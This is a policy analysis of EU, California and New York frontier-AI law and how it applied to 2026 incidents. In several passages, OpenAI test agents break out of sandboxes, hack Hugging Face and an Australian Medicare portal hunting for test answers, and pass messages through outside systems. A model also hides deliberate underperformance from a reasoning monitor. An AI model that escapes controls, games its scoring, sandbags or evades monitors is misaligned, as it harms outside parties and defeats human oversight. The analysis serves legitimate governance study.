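OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reached outside systems while the companies were testing them. Constantin reports that, according to lawyers, the Act does not cover such testing because it exempts research. The exemption is in the definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Another article excludes research, testing and development before release from the whole Act. If the lawyers are right, a company could let an unreleased model escape repeatedly without breaking any of these rules.

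There are also good arguments that providers' duties begin before release. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may arise from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use, which would be odd if their duties began only at release. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also treat a model's life as beginning with the main training run. But the guidelines are the Commission's reading of the law, and the Court of Justice may read it differently.

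A company that builds a model into its own internal tools does not always count as having put it on the market. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. A powerful model that writes a company's software every day might therefore fall under the Act before any customer can buy it. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that is only being tested.

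The answer may also differ between the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face incident. The exemption covers only models not yet on the market, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) identifies one of the two as Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU, it would struggle to describe the model as a research prototype. Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. That makes it awkward for the company to argue later that the Act did not apply, although it may have reported the hack only as a precaution.

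This dispute could decide how much the AI Office can do about dangers that appear before release. The EU wrote duties that mention development but also wrote an exemption for development, and left the courts to reconcile the two.

### What counts as a serious incident

Even where the Act applies, providers have to report only "serious" incidents. These are events that have already led, directly or indirectly, to a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

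Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test and obtains the passwords to a power company's control system, but is shut down before it uses them. A regulator would need to know about the escape as a warning, but the developer could argue that it had nothing to report because nobody was hurt and the power stayed on. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because they provide this kind of warning.

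The Code partly closes this gap by setting a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which include a model copying its own weights out of the company. But only companies that signed the safety chapter have accepted that deadline, so Meta could rely on the narrower definition in the Act.

Companies sometimes report more than the definition seems to require. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, which is hard to describe as serious harm. Cornelißen points out that OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about this weeks before the company publicly admitted it on 5 September. Regnier would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay". He said incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and must be precise about what the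 company will do next.

### Too few inspectors, and people who might tip them off

Stan reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, gave a similar figure in June for those working on AI safety. These few dozen people have to oversee every provider of a frontier model in the EU. Anthropic is moving nearly three times as many employees to safety and security work.

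The Commission is still building its capacity to enforce the AI Act. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported in August that the Commission was hiring. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a Scientific Panel of 60 experts, who met on 9 October to discuss models that had escaped control. Virkkunen also promised more capacity to test models by 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

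In the example above, the developer's decision to run its tests depended on the chance of punishment, and more staff would raise that chance. Another 100 inspectors at €150,000 each would cost only €15 million a year, but finding people with the right skills would be harder.

The AI Office is small and depends heavily on what others tell it. After the Hugging Face hack, Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. 高 (2026) reports this criticism in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* and describes three channels that might alert the office to the next case sooner. Anyone can complain to the office about a suspected breach. A business that builds products on another company's model can complain about the provider, for example over inadequate documentation. People who work with AI providers can use a separate, confidential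 whistleblower tool.

The business channel could be particularly useful. A bank that has built a service on a model sees faults the public doesn't notice and has a commercial reason to want them fixed. But it may hesitate to accuse a supplier it can't easily replace.

Employees know more than outsiders about what a developer does, but they risk retaliation if they report it. A member of a safety team may be the only person outside management who knows that the company cut its tests short. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation by their employers, but only through the laws and courts of the member states. Most employees of the leading developers work in the United States, so an engineer in San Francisco who reported an employer to the AI Office would probably have to rely on American law.

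## California's SB 53: companies write the rules and the state holds them to them

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in or near San Francisco, so California can regulate them more directly than the AI Office in Brussels can. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The state doesn't approve the framework, but a developer that departs from it breaks the law, and the Attorney General can sue for a penalty.

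### From a vetoed bill to "trust but verify"

California's first attempt was stricter. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required their developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to undergo an outside audit every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage.

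OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes the veto message, in which Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

Newsom then sought advice from a group of academics led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* of June 2025 proposed an approach called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie study with many contributors, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they have most of the technical knowledge. In return, the companies disclose their evidence,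 and public bodies check it. The approach is meant for a period when officials know too little to write good detailed rules but may not be able to wait until they know more.

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a narrower bill, and he expanded it along these lines. The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored it, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that he described it as a blueprint for other states.

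The new law had no shutdown requirement, no compulsory audit and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard with Governor Newsom on a "meaningful and impactful" bill that the governor would sign.

### Who must do what

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

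Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, including facts such as its release date, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Developers must also report certain incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

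Large developers have heavier duties. Their frameworks must cover ten topics, including how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply, how they use outside evaluators and how they protect unreleased model weights. Their transparency reports must summarise the risk assessments they made under the framework and the results. They must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another "reasonable schedule".

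The civil penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that hid a reportable incident would break the law but owe nothing under the penalty clause.

A company can also change its framework at any time. If the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. No one has to accept the justification, so a developer can lawfully drop an inconvenient promise and then release the model, but it breaks the law if it releases the model first and changes the promise later.

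### Employees who warn the state

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they protect people who report illegal acts, while many of AI's dangers were still legal.

SB 53 partly answers them. An employee who has reasonable cause to think that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk may report it, even if the company has broken no law. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the report. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports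 and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

But these protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". If an engineer who works on training speed learns that a model has been disabling its monitoring software, the special protection probably does not apply, because managing safety risks is not the engineer's job. California's general whistleblower law still protects the engineer, but only for reporting apparent breaches of the law. The open letter criticized this gap, which remains for most of a developer's staff. Contractors, who do much of the testing, also fall outside the definition.

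The act also limits who may receive the report. A covered employee can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The act does not mention journalists or foreign regulators, so it would not help an employee who went to the AI Office in Brussels.

New York's general whistleblower law protects a broader group of people, including former employees and independent contractors as well as current staff. It covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety as well as illegal acts. A contractor who tests models in New York may therefore have better protection than an engineer at the same company's headquarters in California.

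### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had its first public test five weeks after it took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the company's first to reach the "High" level for cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

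According to the Midas Project, a High rating for cyberattacks meant that OpenAI needed safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its users or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have them. The company replied that only a model that could also work on its own for long periods needed them, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with the model.

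OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of autonomy. It relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing long tasks without help. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The timing of OpenAI's clarification is a problem whichever reading is right. An unclear promise doesn't restrain a developer much if the developer can explain what it meant in the same document that announces the release. A court could decide what the words meant, but only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, so the Midas Project cannot bring the case itself. Nolan found that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

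### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is the company's official framework under SB 53 and also summarises the safety framework that the EU's Code of Practice requires. It covers four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

For three of these, OpenAI defined tiers from 1 to 3. A Tier 1 model in the loss-of-control category can complete complex tasks, but less well than human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests. At Tier 2, it does sustained work about as well as an expert and can reliably avoid detection in many kinds of tests. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably show whether it is evading human control.

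In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times by releasing models without these ratings. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) lists the releases as a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards mentioned the tiers. OpenAI had instead rated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

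OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how far the two systems overlap.

| Danger | Tiers in the governance framework | What OpenAI reported for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 1 to 3 | "Critical", which has almost the same definition as Tier 3 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 1 to 3 | "High" for biology and chemistry, which resembles Tier 2 |
| Loss of control | 1 to 3, mostly "exploratory" | Many test results, but no overall rating |
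| Harmful manipulation | None | No rating |

So a careful reader can work out two of the ratings. The missing manipulation rating is hard to call a breach because OpenAI never defined tiers for manipulation. The dispute is mainly about loss of control.

This rating would have been useful. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose and to hide this from a monitor that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The monitor caught less than 11% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for the previous model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform secretly. Outside such tests, OpenAI found Astra better behaved than its predecessor. The ability to avoid detection is part of what separates Tier 2 from Tier 1, but readers cannot tell which tier OpenAI thought Astra had reached.

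OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the governance framework explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". OpenAI had expressly named the governance framework, the newer of the two, as the one SB 53 requires the company to follow, but this description makes it sound like a guide for regulators.

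The wording gives OpenAI a better defence. In the governance framework, the company says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It promises to publish "details" of its assessments when it releases a model but does not promise to publish the tiers, so leaving them out may be consistent with the framework.

The statute is harder to get around. It requires a large developer to publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework, and their results. OpenAI's framework commits it to reviewing the tiers in each category before it accepts the remaining risk. So OpenAI either did this for loss of control and had a result to summarise, or departed from its framework. OpenAI could reply that the system card's long sections on alignment and monitoring are the summary, and that the law does not require a number. A court might accept this, but the company would probably have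 to show that it had made the assessment.

### Three violations and a $3 million limit

Penalties under SB 53 depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each. If a court found that each of the three releases was a violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million.

Even the smallest company that these penalties cover could afford $3 million. Its revenue is just over $500 million a year, so $3 million is about 0.6% of that, or roughly two days' sales. The EU's limit for a company that size is 3% of revenue, five times as high. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Midas Project article from earlier in 2026, Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company would take in $3 million in about 80 minutes.

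The imaginary developer that stood to gain $40 million by skipping its tests would profit from breaking SB 53 even if punishment were certain, unless a court counted at least 40 violations. The act does not explain how to count them. A court could count each release as a violation, or each missing rating. Counting missing ratings would raise the total in OpenAI's case to nine if the court included only the three categories with tiers. SB 53 sets no daily fine, unlike the grid rules and the bill by Senators Schatz and Warner.

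The other consequences of a lawsuit probably deter developers more than the fine does. A lawsuit would let the Attorney General obtain internal documents, and a developer found to have misled the public about catastrophic risk could lose customers. These effects depend on the state bringing a case.

### Whether the law rewards vague promises

Because the state can enforce a company's framework, the company's lawyers have a reason to make it less specific. Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will spend 200 hours attacking every model before release, while another promises to consult experts "as appropriate". If both give experts only 50 hours, only the first has broken the law, although both took equal care.

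Anthropic's response to SB 53 suggests that this incentive is real. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law just before it took effect. The framework defined levels of risk but did not tie any binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, and two months later the company removed the policy's core promise to pause. OpenAI's framework is also cautious. The company writes that it "may" seek advice from outside experts and that its safeguards will suit a model's abilities, but it does not list the safeguards for each tier.

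Exact promises make breaches much easier to see. In August 2025, before the law applied, xAI promised not to release any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a programming model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Under SB 53, a company in xAI's position would have been safer if it had named no limit.

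A company can influence when it has to report. It must publish a transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but its own framework describes how it decides whether a model has changed enough. In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, raising its score on a test of abstract reasoning to 84.6%. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that its assessment of the older model still applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, people used a new frontier model for a week before its safety report came out.

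Gallagher also gives the opposing view of Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI. Ball thinks the law's lack of detail may be a strength because the technology changes too quickly for officials to define the best practices. Schuett and colleagues also favoured starting with principles, but they wanted regulators involved closely enough to judge the companies' methods. SB 53 gives nobody that job, and the Attorney General can enforce the promises a company made but cannot demand better ones.

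One remedy is for someone other than the developers to write the minimum standards. In American accounting, a private expert body writes the rules that listed companies must follow, and a federal agency oversees that body. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a more competitive version for AI. The government would define the results it wanted and license private bodies to work out how developers should achieve them. Developers would have to buy regulation from one of those bodies. That could bring in expertise a state agency lacks, provided the government stopped developers from choosing the most lenient regulator.

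### Why the escaped models fell outside the law

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates California's response to earthquakes and wildfires. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only four kinds of event count:

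- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and there was no sign of damage close to $1 billion, so the first three definitions did not apply. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either. OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily.

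SB 53's exclusion for evaluations appears only in the fourth definition and covers only those designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The Attorney General could therefore argue that the models got around OpenAI's controls when they broke out of its network. It would be harder to show that they did so by deceiving OpenAI, since they exploited a software flaw, and that the episode materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

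The definitions leave out other events that a government would want to know about. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of OpenAI's best model, SB 53 would not require OpenAI to report the theft until somebody was hurt. Under the safety chapter of the EU's Code, a signatory would have five days to report it.

The public may also learn little about the incidents the law does cover, because reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but it must combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names. When California sued OpenAI over the hack, the title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

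### Frontier models below the compute threshold

A bigger gap may be opening in the definition of a frontier model. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

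If Kaplan is right, SB 53 did not require a transparency report for most of the Claude models released in the act's first year. Anthropic is still a frontier developer, and needs a framework, if it has trained or begun to train even one model above the threshold. But the framework only has to cover models above the threshold. The act requires developers to report incidents involving those models, but only encourages them to report incidents involving smaller ones. The whistleblower rules are broader, because they also protect covered employees of a frontier developer who report dangers from its smaller general-purpose models.

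A fixed threshold covers less as training methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two thirds every year, a model that would have needed 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025 could be trained with about 2.2 × 10^25 in 2027. It would be just as capable and dangerous, but well below the threshold.

A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which is called distillation. The act counts the compute used to train and later modify the small model, but does not mention the compute used for the large one. A company could sell only the small model and keep the large one for internal use, though the large one would still be subject to the rules on internal use.

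Only the developer knows for certain whether a model is above the compute threshold. Outsiders had assumed that the best Claude models were above it. If outsiders cannot estimate compute accurately, they cannot tell whether a missing report is a breach.

In 2024 Newsom objected to SB 1047 partly because it concentrated on the largest models, but the law he signed a year later used the same threshold of 10^26 training operations. The legislature expected its definition of covered models to become outdated, so California's Department of Technology must recommend annually, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update it. The department must consider whether outsiders could check which models the definition covers. The department can only advise, so any change would need a new law.

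Lawmakers could lower the threshold to 10^25, the EU's figure, but this would bring in more ordinary models, and the threshold would need revising again. They could instead cover every general-purpose model from a company whose spending on AI research exceeds a set amount, which auditors could check in its accounts. A test of what a model can do would track the danger most closely, but it could not apply before training. A workable combination would use spending to decide which companies are covered and capability tests to decide which of their models need the most care.

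### New York and Illinois

Ziosi reports that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stronger bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to drop the ban and bring the bill closer to California's law.

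New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each one after that. If a court found three violations and treated two of them as repeats, the maximum would be $7 million, which is still small for a company with billions in revenue.

New York is also setting up an office for frontier AI in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. California divided the work among the Office of Emergency Services, the Department of Technology and the Attorney General, none of which specialises in regulating companies' technical practices. A single office has a better chance of building the expertise to question a developer's assessment. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody yet knows how its office will use its powers.

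Illinois followed with SB 315. In its federal blueprint of June 2026, OpenAI proposed turning SB 315, SB 53 and the RAISE Act into national rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. A company that operates in all three states can use much of the same documentation for each law, but must meet the shortest deadline that applies.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI urged Newsom to align California's rules with federal and international ones. OpenAI (2025) asked him to imagine how hard the space race would have been if state regulations had held back California's aerospace companies. A year later, after the Hugging Face hack, the company called on the state to strengthen SB 53.

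Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal, which would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. They would also have to improve cybersecurity throughout development so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

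This describes the Hugging Face hack closely. It would improve on the current law, which mostly applies only after someone is hurt. But the state would learn nothing from a duty to monitor unless developers also had to report what they found. The proposal might also not cover cases like the agents that used an Austrian wiki as a message board, since that did not require stealing confidential information. A broader rule would require developers to report whenever a model reached any outside system without permission.

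The change would cost OpenAI less than it would cost a competitor that had not started the work. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's own new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and a meaningful amount of compute, and raises the concern that such rules could protect large companies from competition. The concern is reasonable but easy to exaggerate, because start-ups would be exempt if the new duties applied only to companies with revenue above $500 million. The duties would be hardest on a company such as Mistral or xAI if the law covered it but it had much less money than OpenAI.

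### Placing auditors inside the companies

A more ambitious reform would permanently station auditors inside the companies. Schuett and colleagues suggested something similar in 2024. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps resident inspectors at commercial nuclear plants, and federal examiners work full-time in the largest banks.

A resident auditor could address several of the problems SB 53 has had so far. The auditor could read the training records and confirm how much compute a model had used. In September 2026, the auditor could have told the Attorney General whether OpenAI had assessed Astra for loss of control, which outsiders could only guess at. If an agent escaped from a test, the state would not have to wait for the company to decide whether the event was reportable.

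This would supply much of the verification that SB 53 lacks. A large developer must now disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require it to involve any. The Carnegie study supports the law but concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and fuller information about serious incidents.

Resident auditors would need clear rules to apply, though. Gallagher points out that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find the company compliant, because the framework is easy to satisfy. Auditors could also come to favor the company they audit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant for this reason.

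The field is small enough that people already move between the companies and those who advise on regulating them. Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's expert group, now works at Anthropic. Another contributor to the Carnegie study has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which badly needs such expertise. The state could require a waiting period before its auditors can work for developers they have inspected, but this would make auditors harder to recruit.

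### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not overturn SB 53 by itself. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the law is invalid.

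In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws. Gallagher notes that its recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. If Congress had followed them, American law would no longer have required large developers to keep to their safety frameworks. Congress could pre-empt the state laws without starting again by building on them, as OpenAI proposed.

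A good argument for a single national law is that developers sell the same model in every state, so fifty sets of definitions and deadlines would create a lot of paperwork without making the model safer. California applied the same reasoning to its own cities. SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco cannot regulate that risk the way Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated gene laboratories in 1977.

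SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to let developers follow a federal standard for reporting incidents instead of the state's, if one is adopted that is at least as strict. A developer that chose the federal standard and then ignored it would still be breaking California law. The office must withdraw the option if the federal standard becomes weaker than the state's. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so these provisions would no longer apply if Congress pre-empted the whole act.

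## OpenAI's escaped agents: using general law where the AI rules fall short

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over cyberattacks that its AI agents had carried out during internal testing. The state based the case on a law against unfair business practices and an 1872 law against public nuisances, not on SB 53. The nuisance law is more often used against things like smoke and polluted water.

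### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI agent is software that uses a model and tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it never meant to release. Many agents running on these models worked in sandboxes with no internet access and no approved way to contact one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around both limits. By late May some agents had reached the internet and were leaving messages for others on a shared internal system. One OpenAI team noticed, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know what the messages meant. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared system. Staff repaired it and restarted the tests, and by 8 July agents were back online.

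The tests measured how well the models could hack, so OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses in its products. In one test, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck on these tasks looked for the answers elsewhere, and some broke into Hugging Face because they thought it might have them. Other agents refused to take part, and one called the hacking "clearly unethical". The agents that went ahead gained nothing, and most already had an answer that would have passed but wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring program required more.

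California alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face detected the attack itself. On 16 July, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had informed law enforcement but did not know which model was behind the attack.

OpenAI learned almost by accident that the attackers were its own agents. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the events from a talk the company gave in August. On 19 July OpenAI discovered an attack on its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel login credentials that the agents had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI then realised who the attackers were, and it said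 so publicly on 21 July.

The agents got into five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the models it hosts for the public. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and admitted that it had monitored many of its training runs but not these tests. It estimated that the monitoring system it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

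### The Medicare portal and other breaches

The day before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, it described a separate case in which an unreleased model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) added in updates to its first statement that agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack.

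OpenAI then searched the records of billions of test and training runs and found that an agent had broken into an Australian government website in June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline, based on documents the government released in November. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent hacked into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

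The breach happened on 19 June, and OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August. The company told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox that takes security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency saw the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "unacceptable" when he revealed it on 24 September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Albanese ordered an urgent review and sought advice on whether to refer the matter to the federal police. Three other government systems may also have been compromised, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

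Unlike in the Hugging Face attack, the agent in the Medicare case was supposed to be using the internet, so a better sandbox would not have stopped it. OpenAI would have needed to make the agent accept a refusal, or to notice when it didn't.

### From a letter to a lawsuit

Several states reacted to the Hugging Face attack before California took formal action. In August a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI to demand an explanation (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence that a court can enforce.

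Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, opened a formal investigation into OpenAI in September. He had already cleared the company's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

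On 30 September Bonta's office served its own subpoena, which it announced the next day in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026). That was the day after OpenAI signed the White House Accord. Cheng's *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Bonta told a business conference the matter was a "top priority" and that his office was also looking closely at Anthropic. The Federal Trade Commission was reportedly about to expand its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

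California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by withholding details of the incidents it knew about.

Bonta filed the lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

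No court has ruled on any of this. The comparison between 80 and 27 also depends on what each side counts as losing control, which could range from an agent leaving a forbidden message to one taking over another company's servers. OpenAI may have had little reason to publish the undisclosed cases if most were minor, but if they resembled the Medicare breach, other victims may not know that anyone broke in. The state says it cannot tell how serious the cases are as a whole because OpenAI has refused to give it the details.

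OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what went wrong and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, had investigated the models' behaviour and published their findings in August. In the statement Boone quotes, Pusateri neither confirmed nor disputed the figure of 80.

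### Unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The state needs to prove only one of the three. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. To decide whether a practice is unfair, judges often weigh its harm against its benefits. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to show that any particular customer believed a false statement or lost money.

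Deception is probably the most promising of these for California. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI has since conceded that its monitors were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. It could still argue that its assurances were accurate for most of its work, or that they were too general to mislead anyone. The result may depend on exactly what OpenAI promised and which models those promises covered.

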